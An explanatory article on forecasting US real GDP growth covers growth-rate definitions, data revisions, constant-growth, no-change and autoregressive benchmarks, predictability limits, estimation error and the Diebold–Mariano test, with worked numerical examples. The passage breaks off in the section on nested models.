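# Why forecasts of real GDP growth rarely beat simple benchmarks beyond the next quarter or two

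## What is forecast, and what counts as a simple benchmark

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces, adjusted for changes in prices. Its growth rate is the usual measure of how fast an economy is expanding. Central banks, finance ministries, commercial banks and research institutes publish forecasts of it, many of them quarter by quarter for a year or more ahead. Economists judge these forecasts by comparing them with simple rules, such as assuming that growth will equal its past average. If a large model or a panel of experts cannot beat such a rule, it has not made the forecast more accurate. Researchers have made this comparison many times, and their results look more contradictory than they are, partly because they measure growth in different ways and use the name "random walk" for two different rules.

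### Three growth rates

Quarter-on-quarter growth compares GDP in one quarter with GDP in the quarter before. In the United States the Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, compiles the figures and usually publishes this rate annualised, that is, as the percentage by which GDP would rise if it kept up the same pace for four quarters. With Y(t) for real GDP in quarter t:

quarterly rate = 100 × (Y(t) / Y(t−1) − 1)

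annual rate = 100 × ((Y(t) / Y(t−1))⁴ − 1)

In BEA's worked example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion at the end of 2003, which is growth of 1.0 percent at a quarterly rate and 4.0 percent at an annual rate. Researchers often prefer logarithms because changes in logs add up exactly across quarters; 400 times the change in log GDP gives 3.9 percent for the same quarter. Annualising makes forecast errors about four times as large in percentage points, but it hardly affects a comparison of two forecasts of the same quarter.

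Year-on-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. It is roughly the sum of the last four quarterly growth rates, so a forecast of it can include rates that statisticians have already published. For example, the year-on-year rate two quarters from now still includes one published quarterly rate. Breitung and Knüppel (2018) work through the case of inflation in *How far can we forecast?*, and the same arithmetic applies to GDP.

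Calendar-year growth compares the average level of GDP over one year with the average over the year before. If GDP rises by 1 percent in every quarter of one year and then stays flat throughout the next, quarterly growth in the flat year is zero, but calendar-year growth is 1.5 percent, all of it from growth before the year began. Because so much of the two annual measures reflects past growth, the choice of measure can change how well a forecast appears to perform.

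### What a forecaster knows, and when

BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP, the "advance" estimate, only after the quarter ends, near the end of the following month. It then publishes a "second" and a "third" estimate at monthly intervals. According to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023), annual updates each September revise at least the five most recent years, and comprehensive updates occur about every five years. In a comprehensive update, BEA recalculates quarterly figures as far back as 1947.

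Revisions are large relative to the growth rates being forecast. Between 1996 and 2022 the average revision, ignoring its sign, was 0.5 percentage point from the advance to the second estimate, and about 1.2 points from the advance to the latest (BEA's table puts it at 1.3). More recently, on 29 October, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Four weeks later BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3. Revisions also continue after the first three months. For the last quarter of 2020, BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates* shows 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent in the first three releases, and later values between 3.9 and 4.5.

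Economists call each published version of the series a vintage, and they call the figures available on the day of a forecast real-time data. The distinction matters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey of US private-sector forecasters run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. According to Stark's *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2010), the panel receives the questionnaire after the advance estimate for the previous quarter and replies before the second estimate. A forecaster replying in mid-November 2026 would have taken third-quarter growth to be 3.4 percent, because the figure of 4.3 percent did not yet exist. The first official number for the fourth quarter was more than two months away.

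That forecaster therefore has to estimate the present as well as the future. A nowcast is an estimate of growth in the current quarter, made before the official figure is released and based on data already published for part of the quarter. According to Stark, SPF panelists can be assumed to have interest rates and labour-market figures for the first month, but they generally lack that month's industrial production and consumer prices. Nowcasts stay in use after the quarter ends, until the official figure arrives. Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2026Q3 Advance GDP Release* (2026), a blog post of 28 October, charts nowcasts from the Atlanta and New York Feds for a quarter that had ended four weeks earlier.

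The horizon, h, is the number of quarters ahead, with the current quarter as h = 0 and the next as h = 1. Stark counts this way, as do Breitung and Knüppel. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* labels the same SPF forecasts "Step1" to "Step5", with Step1 as the current quarter. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, count from the last quarter in the data, so for a forecast made in mid-quarter, one step ahead is also the current quarter. Reading one step as h = 1 would overstate by a quarter how far ahead forecasters can see. Forecasts with the same h can also be made at different points in the quarter. The Consensus Economics forecasts that Breitung and Knüppel study come from the last month of the quarter, several weeks later than the SPF's.

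### Three benchmarks

In an invented example, the annualized quarterly growth rates for the past eight quarters are 4, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5 percent, oldest first. The ninth quarter, T, is under way. The last published growth rate is g(T−1), here 5, and f(T+h) is the forecast at horizon h.

The constant-growth benchmark is the past average, m, at every horizon:

f(T+h) = m

The eight rates average 3 percent, so that is the forecast for the current quarter and every quarter after it. The actual U.S. average is similar, at 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

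The no-change benchmark, or persistence, repeats the latest observed growth rate:

f(T+h) = g(T−1)

In this example, the rule gives a forecast of 5 percent at every horizon. With real data, the forecast depends on which vintage of the data is used. For the last quarter of 2026, this rule gave 3.4 percent in mid-November and 4.3 percent after November 25, while the constant-growth forecast barely changed.

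An autoregressive benchmark comes from a regression of growth on its own recent values. With one lag, an AR(1), the forecast for the current quarter is a + b × g(T−1), and the forecaster feeds each answer back in to get the next quarter. Repeating that step gives

f(T+h) = c + bʰ⁺¹ × (g(T−1) − c), where c = a / (1 − b)

Least squares on the invented series gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so c = 3. The latest growth rate is 2 points above c, and in the forecast this gap halves each quarter.

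| Benchmark | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-growth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No-change | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AR(1) | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.13 |

A year ahead, the autoregression and the average give almost the same forecast, while the no-change forecast is still 5 percent. The choice between an average and an autoregression therefore matters mostly at short horizons, but the no-change forecast can stay far from both at any horizon.

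The autoregressions used as benchmarks differ in their number of lags. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates* uses an AR(2), which has two lags. Attolico (2025) uses three in *Opening the Black Box*, a thesis on nowcasting Singapore's GDP. Stark uses a statistical criterion to choose the number again each quarter. He also runs a "direct" version, which fits a separate equation for each horizon instead of feeding earlier forecasts back into a single equation.

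### Two rules called "random walk"

A random walk is a series whose next value equals its present value plus an unpredictable step. The best forecast is the present value. If the steps have a non-zero average, called drift, the best forecast adds that average once for every period ahead.

Papers use "random walk" for two different benchmarks for GDP growth. If the level of log GDP follows a random walk with drift, its forecast rises by the same amount each quarter, so the growth forecast is a constant, 3 percent in the example. This is the constant-growth benchmark. If the growth rate itself follows a random walk without drift, the growth forecast is the last growth rate, 5 percent. This is the no-change benchmark. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2005), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, use "random walk" for a constant forecast of growth in income, industrial production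 and employment, while Stark uses it for no change in the growth rate. D'Agostino and colleagues apply the term to the levels of those three series, but for prices they apply it to a rate of change, annual inflation.

It also matters whether the benchmark includes drift. *Simple forecasting models* explains that without drift, the long-run forecast is a horizontal line from the last observation. For the level of GDP, that would mean forecasting zero growth forever, which is a weak benchmark in an economy where growth has averaged 3 percent.

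### Errors and ratios

A forecast error is the actual growth rate minus the forecast. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors from many forecasts at the same horizon. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE and is measured in percentage points. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point, so a single deep recession can dominate the average.

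The MSE ratio divides a forecaster's MSE by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the forecaster had the smaller MSE. Suppose a forecaster's errors over four rounds were 1, −1, 2 and 0, and those of the constant-growth rule were 2, −1, 1 and −2. The MSEs are 1.5 and 2.5, so the ratio is 0.6. Many papers report the ratio of RMSEs instead, which is 0.77 for the same errors, so a "23 percent improvement" in one paper and a "40 percent improvement" in another may describe the same performance.

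Theil's U, after the econometrician Henri Theil, is this RMSE ratio under an older name:

U = √(sum of squared forecast errors / sum of squared errors of a naive forecast)

Breitung and Knüppel note that the naive forecast typically assumes no change, but that the average is a more natural choice for a stationary series, roughly one that keeps returning to a stable mean, as growth rates tend to do. A Theil's U for GDP growth is hard to interpret without knowing which of these two forecasts is in the denominator.

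A forecast's measured error also depends on which release of GDP counts as "actual." A forecast of 3.1 percent for the third quarter of 2026 was off by 0.3 point on 29 October and by 1.2 points on 25 November, after the GDP estimate was revised. The revision made its squared error sixteen times as large. Stark scores the SPF against five versions of actual growth, from the initial release to the latest data he had. Breitung and Knüppel use the second vintage.

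### Out-of-sample tests

An autoregression contains the constant-growth rule as the special case b = 0. Adding this coefficient can therefore never worsen the least-squares fit to a given stretch of past data, even if last quarter's growth is useless for prediction. Economists remove this advantage by running out-of-sample tests. They go back to a past date, estimate the rule using only data up to that date, make a forecast, and record the error, then repeat the process one quarter later. The stricter tests also use the data vintage that existed at each date, as Stark does for his benchmarks.

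Researchers must also choose how much past data to use in each estimate, so "the past average" can mean different forecasts. The constant-growth rule can be tested on the invented series, starting after the fourth quarter, in three ways. With a fixed window, the average is estimated once, from the first four quarters, and the forecast stays at 2.25 percent. An expanding (or recursive) window adds each new quarter to the sample, and the forecast for the ninth quarter is 3 percent. A rolling window of four quarters drops the oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one, and the forecast for the ninth quarter is 3.75 percent.

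The windows used in practice are longer. Stark estimates his autoregressions on a rolling 60 quarters. D'Agostino and colleagues use a rolling ten-year window because, they argue, large, lasting changes in the economy can make estimates from the whole past less accurate. They use expanding windows as a check. When nothing fundamental has changed, an expanding window gives steadier estimates because it uses more data. Breitung and Knüppel instead compare forecasts with the average of the evaluation period itself, which no forecaster could have known at the time. Because that average is the best constant forecast for those quarters, it is slightly harder to beat than an average from real-time data.

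### The claim

Economists who doubt GDP forecasts beyond the next quarter or two are referring to forecasts of quarter-on-quarter growth in real GDP, whether from statistical models, central banks or private forecasters. They compare these forecasts with a simple benchmark, either constant growth or an autoregression with a few lags. The comparison uses the out-of-sample MSE ratio, which is the forecast's mean squared error divided by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast was more accurate. On this view, forecasters usually beat the benchmark for the current quarter (h = 0) and often for the next (h = 1), but from h = 2 onward their ratio is seldom significantly below 1. A significance test is needed because a ratio of 0.95 over sixty quarters may be due to luck.

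A ratio well under 1 that lasted across decades and countries would refute this claim, but one forecaster's few good years at h = 4 would not. Beating the no-change benchmark would not refute it either, because quarterly growth varies too much for its last value to be a good forecast. The claim is about growth rather than the level of GDP, which is easy to forecast in one sense. Adding 3 percent to today's American GDP usually gives a figure within a few percent of next year's, but it predicts nothing about growth except its average.

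## How much of GDP growth could be predicted in principle

Even a forecaster who understood the economy perfectly would make errors, because part of each quarter's growth comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. *Measuring Predictability* (Diebold and Kilian, 2001) therefore concludes that a poor record does not by itself show that the forecaster failed, since the series may be hard to forecast. How hard depends on how much the available data help predict later quarters, and a short calculation gives a good idea of this for GDP growth.

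### The best forecast when growth has a short memory

Suppose that quarterly growth follows an AR(1):

g(t) − m = φ × (g(t−1) − m) + e(t)

Here m is average growth, e(t) is an unforeseeable shock, and φ is the fraction of last quarter's gap from the average that carries over into this quarter. The variance of growth, σ², is its average squared distance from m. The number of quarters after the last published one is s, so s = 1 is the current quarter and s = h + 1. After s quarters, a fraction φˢ of the original gap remains, and φˢ is also the correlation between growth rates s quarters apart.

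The constant-growth forecast misses by the whole gap between actual growth and m, so its expected squared error is σ² at every horizon.

The no-change forecast misses by the difference between two growth rates. Each has variance σ², and their correlation is φˢ, which gives

σ² + σ² − 2φˢσ² = 2σ²(1 − φˢ)

The best forecast starts from m and adds φˢ times the latest gap. That addition has variance φ²ˢσ². What remains is the effect of shocks that arrive after the forecast, and its variance is

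σ²(1 − φ²ˢ)

With φ = 0.35, which is in the range of estimates for the United States, the expected squared errors as multiples of σ² are:

| s | h | Constant-growth | No-change | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.91 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.9998 |

So knowing the true equation reduces mean squared error, relative to forecasting the average, by 12 percent in the current quarter, 1.5 percent in the next, and under 0.2 percent after that. In root mean squared error, the first two gains are only 6 percent and 0.8 percent. The gains shrink this fast because the horizon is an exponent on φ, and squaring the errors doubles that exponent.

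The no-change rule does badly throughout. It beats the average only if φˢ exceeds one half, which requires φ above 0.5 for the current quarter and above 0.84 three quarters later. Its trouble is that it moves too much. For any forecast with the right average, Breitung and Knüppel break the expected squared error into three parts:

variance of growth − 2 × covariance of forecast and growth + variance of the forecast

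A no-change forecast has the same variance as growth, so the last term equals σ², and a weak covariance is too small to offset it.

Professional forecasters can make a milder version of the same mistake. A forecast with half the standard deviation of growth and a correlation of 0.2 with actual growth contains information, yet its expected squared error is 1 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05 times the variance of growth, slightly worse than always forecasting average growth. If the forecaster cut every departure from the average by 60 percent, the error would fall to 0.96 times the variance. Little is predictable at long horizons, so the best forecast there stays close to the average.

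### How persistent growth is

Estimates of φ for the United States are low and depend on the treatment of extreme quarters. For 1947 to mid-2025, *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) puts the correlation between growth in one quarter and the next at about 0.1, barely outside the range that chance alone would produce. An estimator that limits the influence of outliers gives more than 0.2, both for adjacent quarters and for quarters two apart. The pandemic probably accounts for much of the difference, because GDP collapsed in the second quarter of 2020 and rebounded in the third, and such a sharp reversal lowers the ordinary estimate. Breitung and Knüppel estimate 0.42 using data from 1996 to early 2016, before the pandemic.

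Under an AR(1), each estimate implies a predictable share of φ²ˢ:

| φ | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 12% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The disagreement over φ therefore matters for forecasts of the current quarter but hardly at all for forecasts a year ahead. For a tenth of the variance to be predictable at s = 4, φ would have to be about 0.75, far above any of these estimates.

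An AR(1) may be too simple. If φ were 0.2, it would imply a correlation of only 0.04 between growth rates two quarters apart, but the outlier-robust estimate is above 0.2. If the one-quarter and two-quarter correlations were both 0.2, a regression on the last two growth rates would still forecast poorly, explaining about 7 percent of the variance in the next quarter's growth, compared with 4 percent for the AR(1).

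The robust figure also isn't obviously the right one for judging forecasts. It describes ordinary quarters, but the MSE includes every quarter and gives the most weight to extreme ones. A forecaster whose record includes 2020 is therefore scored on the series with the lower correlation.

The picture seems similar outside the United States. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* describes the correlation between successive growth rates as very weak in most countries, and says that models using only a country's own past growth therefore tend to be of little use for short-run forecasts.

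### More information, and two measures of predictability

The AR(1) figures assume a forecaster who looks only at past growth. Real forecasters also use interest rates, orders, surveys and other data, so the figures are not an upper limit on their accuracy. Breitung and Knüppel give an example in which growth depends on last quarter's value of some indicator, plus a shock, and neither the indicator nor the shock has any pattern over time. Growth is then uncorrelated with its own past, so an autoregression doesn't help predict it. A forecaster who sees the indicator can still forecast growth one quarter ahead. That forecaster can do no better than the average two quarters ahead, because the indicator's next value is unpredictable.

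An indicator helps forecast growth at long range only if it leads growth by a long time, or if it is persistent and growth follows it. Low persistence in growth rules out neither, but it makes it less likely that a persistent indicator has a strong influence on growth, since growth would then be persistent too. Diebold and Kilian note that asking whether a series is "predictable" means asking how useful a particular set of information is for forecasting it.

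The usual way to put a number on this is a measure that Charles Nelson proposed in 1976:

R²(h) = 1 − (variance of the forecast error at horizon h) / (variance of growth)

The predictable share is the fraction of the average rule's squared error that a forecast removes. For an AR(1) with known coefficients, it equals φ²ˢ, where φ is the autoregressive coefficient and s is the number of periods ahead. For any forecast that uses its information efficiently, it also equals the squared correlation between forecast and outcome, so removing 10 percent of the average rule's squared error requires a correlation of at least 0.32 with actual growth. When the share is calculated from actual forecast errors, it can be negative, which means the forecast did worse than the average rule.

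Nelson's measure needs a series with a stable variance. The level of GDP does not have one, because it keeps drifting upward and shocks to it may never wear off. Diebold and Kilian get around this by comparing a short-range forecast with a long-range forecast of the same series:

P(j, k) = 1 − (expected loss from the error j quarters ahead) / (expected loss from the error k quarters ahead), with j smaller than k

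The "loss" can be the squared error or any other penalty that grows with the size of the miss, including one that weighs overprediction more heavily than underprediction. With squared errors, a stable variance and a very large k, the measure reduces to Nelson's.

Their two simplest cases show how much P depends on the choice of series. For pure noise, a forecast one quarter ahead is no more accurate than one ten years ahead, so P is zero. For a random walk, the error variance grows in proportion to the horizon, so P is 1 − j/k. If log GDP is a random walk with drift and k is 40 quarters, the level of GDP is 97.5 percent predictable one quarter ahead and 90 percent predictable four quarters ahead. But its growth rate, which is what growth forecasts try to predict, is pure noise around the drift, so its predictable share is zero.

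High estimates of predictability often refer to levels, or to deviations from a trend, rather than to growth rates. For US private investment between 1947 and 1994, Diebold and Kilian found predictability of close to 80 percent one quarter ahead, 20 percent a year ahead and essentially none beyond two years. They measured the log level of investment around a linear trend, which is predictable in the short run because investment slumps tend to last several quarters.

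How predictable a series appears can depend as much on the method used to remove its trend as on the economy. In one simulation of a standard business-cycle model, the variables differed widely in how predictable they were. After filtering with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common tool for separating a smooth trend from short-run movements, nearly all of them showed much the same pattern. The technology shock that drives the model also showed this pattern when filtered by itself, so the pattern came from the filter.

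### Beating a random walk

The formulas also make it possible to ask how well a plain average would have scored in somebody else's test. Against the no-change rule, the average has an MSE ratio of

1 / (2 × (1 − φˢ))

If growth is noise, the long-run average has half the mean squared error of a random walk, so the ratio of their root mean squared errors is 0.71. A forecaster who uses only that average can therefore report a "29 percent improvement on a random walk" at every horizon. Knowing an AR(1) process perfectly adds little. With φ = 0.35 and s = 4, the ratio is 0.712 for both the average and the best possible forecast.

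This comparison makes the results in *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues, 2026) look less impressive. The paper builds 244 indicators of topic, tone, tense and uncertainty from more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles on monetary policy, and tests them in ten forecasting methods, including penalised regressions, decision trees, neural networks and combinations of these. The target is quarter-on-quarter growth, measured as the log difference of real GDP, so overlapping quarters do not inflate the results. Over the test period, from 2003 to the third quarter of 2023, every method beat the random walk at every horizon, with RMSE ratios between 0.64 and 0.77.

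| Quarters ahead (s) | Range of the ten methods | Plain average, growth is noise | Plain average, φ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Ayivodji and colleagues do not give the formula for their random walk, which could be either of the two rules called by that name. If it were the constant-growth rule, newspaper coverage would account for 42 to 52 percent of the variance of Canadian growth two years ahead, and would predict growth nearly as well at two years as at one quarter. Nothing else known about GDP growth makes this plausible, and real predictive power should fade as the horizon lengthens. If it is the no-change rule, forecasts close to the average would produce ratios that settle a little above 0.7 and stay there.

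The pandemic could also explain the lower ratios at one quarter. If growth is 11 points below average in one quarter, 9 points above in the next, and exactly average otherwise, the plain average's squared errors add up to 121 + 81 = 202. One quarter ahead, the no-change rule misses the slump by 11 points, the rebound by 20 and the return to normal by 9, so its squared errors add up to 602 and the average's RMSE ratio against it is 0.58. Two or more quarters ahead, the no-change total is 404 and the ratio returns to 0.71. A test period with one such episode among ordinary quarters would give the plain average a ratio between 0.58 and 0.71 at one quarter. The significance tests also fit a result that depends on a few extreme quarters, since 26 of the 50 comparisons are significant at the 10 percent level but none at the 5 percent level, and none of those one quarter ahead is significant at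 either level.

The newspapers may still have held information about growth. A comparison with the average would show whether they did. Ayivodji and colleagues name an autoregression as a second benchmark, but their GDP table gives ratios only against the random walk.

### Predictability from overlapping quarters

Annual growth rates can look predictable even when quarterly growth is pure noise. The year-on-year rate for the current quarter combines four quarterly rates, three of which are already published. All four have the same variance, so 75 percent of the variance of the year-on-year rate looks predictable at s = 1. The share falls to 50 percent at s = 2 and 25 percent at s = 3. At s = 4 all four quarterly rates are unpublished and the share is zero. In terms of h, a forecaster with no ability appears informative for the current quarter and the two after it.

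A decent nowcast extends this by one quarter, as Breitung and Knüppel point out for inflation. At h = 3, the current quarter is the oldest of the four quarters in the year-on-year rate, so a forecaster who can predict half of the variance of the current quarter's growth can predict an eighth of the variance of the year-on-year rate.

Overlap also changes which benchmark is hard to beat. If quarterly growth is noise, the no-change forecast of year-on-year growth has half the MSE of the average at s = 1, the same MSE at s = 2 and a higher MSE after that. A forecast that adds up the published quarters and uses the average for the rest has half the MSE of no-change at every horizon up to a year, which again gives an RMSE ratio of 0.71 without any forecasting skill.

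Calendar-year growth draws on seven quarterly rates. In logs, each quarter's level differs from the level a year earlier by four quarterly growth rates, and the four comparisons overlap. Adding them up and dividing by four gives

calendar-year growth ≈ (1×Q2 + 2×Q3 + 3×Q4 of the previous year + 4×Q1 + 3×Q2 + 2×Q3 + 1×Q4 of the year itself) / 4

where each Q stands for growth in that quarter. If the quarters are independent, each one's contribution to the variance is proportional to its squared weight. The squares are 1, 4, 9, 16, 9, 4 and 1, and they sum to 44.

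| Growth known up to | Squared weights known | Share of variance settled |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 of the previous year | 5 | 11% |
| Q4 of the previous year | 14 | 32% |
| Q1 | 30 | 68% |
| Q2 | 39 | 89% |
| Q3 | 43 | 98% |

About a third of the variance in annual-average GDP growth is determined before the year begins, a part economists call the carry-over. A forecaster in December does not know all of it, because the fourth-quarter figure is not published until the end of January, but a nowcast can fill in some of what is missing. By the end of April, when BEA publishes first-quarter GDP, more than two-thirds of the variance is determined, with eight months of the year left.

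A little persistence in quarterly growth makes calendar-year growth more predictable. With φ = 0.35 instead of pure noise, 47 percent of the variance of calendar-year growth is predictable once the previous year's fourth quarter is known, but only about 4 percent of the variance of growth over the coming four quarters is predictable from the same information. A forecaster could therefore be right about "growth next year" quite often while knowing almost nothing about what the economy will do during that year.

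### The cost of estimating the coefficients

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster knows the true φ and the true average. Real forecasters have to estimate both, and estimation errors make their forecasts less accurate.

Consider a regression with k coefficients, counting the constant, fitted to T quarters of data. The forecast misses because of the new shock, and also because the estimated coefficients differ from the true ones. How much the coefficient errors matter for a given quarter depends on how unusual that quarter's predictors are. Statisticians measure this by the quarter's "leverage", which is the variance of the fitted value as a fraction of the shock variance. Within the sample the leverages always add up to k, so their average is k/T. A new quarter that resembles the old ones therefore adds about k/T of the shock variance to the expected squared error:

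expected squared error ≈ σ² × (1 − R²) × (1 + k/T)

R² here is the share that the regression would predict with the true coefficients. The past average is a regression on a constant alone, with k = 1 and R² = 0, so its expected squared error is about σ²(1 + 1/T). Setting the two equal shows what the larger model needs in order to win:

R² > (k − 1) / (T + k)

An autoregression with one lag and a 60-quarter window, the length Stark uses, is worth running only if the predictable share exceeds 1.6 percent. With φ = 0.35, the share is 12 percent for the current quarter and 1.5 percent for the next, just below the threshold. With φ = 0.2, the share for the next quarter is 0.16 percent, and the regression would need more than 600 quarters of data to be worth running. The official US quarterly series, which starts in 1947, has about 320.

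This threshold applies to a separate regression for each horizon. Feeding an autoregression's own forecasts back into it adds less estimation error, because raising the estimated coefficient to a power also shrinks its errors. To a first approximation, the sample then has to be longer than s²(1 − φ²)/φ² quarters. With φ = 0.35, that is 29 quarters at s = 2, 64 at s = 3 and 115 at s = 4. The largest possible gain at s = 4 is only 0.02 percent.

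Simulations by Breitung and Knüppel show how much accuracy is lost when the coefficients have to be estimated. They generated artificial data from an AR(1) with their US estimate of φ = 0.42, fitted a regression for each horizon on samples that started at 100 quarters, and made 50 forecasts. With the true coefficients, the MSE would have been 0.82, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00 times the variance of growth at one to four steps. With estimated coefficients, the ratios were 0.88, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.07. So from the second step on, forecasts from the right model were less accurate than predicting average growth.

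Estimation is only part of the reason. The benchmark is again the average of the evaluation period, which is known only in hindsight. For a series this persistent, hindsight over 50 quarters lowers the benchmark's mean squared error by about 5 percent of the variance. The remaining 2 percent or so matches the estimation error given by k/T for two coefficients and 100 quarters. When Breitung and Knüppel doubled the number of forecasts to 100, the advantage of hindsight halved and the ratio at four steps fell to 1.04.

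They also simulated samples of the same size in which an outside predictor truly explains about 4 percent of the variance one step ahead. The ratio was 1.00 with 50 forecasts and 0.99 with 100, because estimation error and the hindsight benchmark offset nearly all of the predictor's benefit.

Larger models must explain more of the variance to forecast as well as the average. A model with ten predictors and a constant, fitted to 80 quarters, must explain 11 percent. A system that uses four lags of seven variables has 29 coefficients in each equation and, with 120 quarters, must explain 19 percent. The media study had 244 predictors and at most 84 quarters in each estimation window, so ordinary least squares would not have had a unique solution. Penalised regressions can handle that many predictors because they shrink the coefficients toward zero, but when the predictors are weak, this also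 brings the forecast close to the average.

*Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series* combines persistence and estimation error in one measure, "forecast content". This is the proportion by which a model with estimated coefficients has a lower mean squared error than a forecast that simply uses the estimated average. The content horizon is the horizon beyond which the model is no more accurate than that average. The paper gives an approximate formula for autoregressions and shows by simulation that it works well even in fairly small samples.

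Galbraith and Tkacz applied the formula to US and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004 and compared it with the results of actual forecasting exercises. The formula generally gave the higher figure, as expected, because it assumes that the autoregression is the true model, with the right number of lags, and that the forecaster estimates it on the full sample. The exercises had to begin with half the data. Galbraith and Tkacz liken the content horizon to practice in weather forecasting, where the public usually gets daily temperature forecasts for no more than seven days. A meteorologist asked about a date a year away would give the historical average for that date.

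Predictability this low is also hard to measure. In their estimates for quarterly series, the standard error of forecast content one quarter ahead was typically between 0.04 and 0.08. If US growth has a φ of 0.2, its true predictable share one quarter ahead is 0.04, which 35 years of data would not reliably distinguish from zero.

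## How forecasts are tested against a benchmark

Over any run of quarters, one of two forecasts will have the lower mean squared error, even if they are equally good in the long run. Forecasters use a significance test to judge whether the gap is larger than luck would usually produce. The standard test is less reliable for GDP growth because the samples are short and the benchmark is usually a special case of the model it is compared with.

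### The Diebold–Mariano test

The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). It needs only the two sets of forecasts and the outcomes, so it works for a panel of experts as well as for an equation. For each quarter, take the loss difference:

d(t) = benchmark's squared error − forecast's squared error

A positive d means the forecast was closer than the benchmark to actual growth. The null hypothesis is that d averages zero in the long run, and the test statistic is the sample mean of d divided by its standard error.

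The standard error needs care when forecasts reach more than one quarter ahead. A forecast of next quarter's growth misses this quarter's shocks and next quarter's. The forecast made three months later misses next quarter's shocks too, so the two errors are correlated, and eight such forecasts hold less evidence than eight independent ones. With s for the number of quarters after the last published one, as before, and n for the number of forecasts, the calculation is

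ω² = γ(0) + 2 × (γ(1) + … + γ(s−1))

DM = √n × (mean of d) / ω

Here γ(0) is the variance of d and γ(j) is the covariance between values of d that lie j quarters apart. The sum stops at s−1 because the errors of good forecasts made s quarters apart share no shocks.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts growth at s = 2 (h = 1) for eight quarters, and the constant-growth benchmark is 3 percent throughout.

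| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Forecast | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Benchmark's squared error | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast's squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The mean squared errors are 2.25 and 1.25, a ratio of 0.56, and the mean of d is 1. The variance γ(0) is 3.5 and the covariance γ(1) is 1.375, so ω² = 6.25, ω = 2.5 and DM = 1.13. Without the covariance term, the statistic would be 1.51.

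For short samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed two corrections. The researcher multiplies DM by

√((n + 1 − 2s + s(s−1)/n) / n)

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n−1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. In the example the factor is 0.81 and the corrected statistic is 0.92. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 1.89. So a forecaster who cut the mean squared error by 44 percent has not shown any skill, because the whole gain came from two neighbouring quarters.

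With few forecasts and a long horizon, the calculation can fail. If the covariances are negative and large enough in magnitude, the estimate of ω² is also negative and has no square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often this happens. At six steps ahead, the estimate was negative in about 20 percent of samples with 16 forecasts and more than 40 percent of samples with 8, but rarely in samples with 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the result automatically significant in a two-sided test.

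*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) describes the test as a regression of d on a constant, with standard errors that allow for correlation over time. The test assumes only that the mean, variance and covariances of d stay the same over the sample, which is less plausible when the sample includes a quarter like the second of 2020. Researchers can also add explanatory variables to the regression, such as an indicator for recessions, to see whether a forecast's advantage depends on the state of the economy.

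### When the benchmark is a special case of the model

Diebold stresses that he and Mariano intended their test for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. Economists have used it to compare models anyway, but it is unreliable when the models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. The constant-growth rule is a special case of an autoregression, which is itself a special case of any model that adds interest rates or survey data to it. If the added predictors are useless, errors in estimating their coefficients make the larger model's expected squared error higher than the benchmark's.

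A little algebra gives the size of this handicap. Write f₁ for the benchmark's forecast, e₁ for its error, and f₂ and e₂ for the larger model's. Then

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)²

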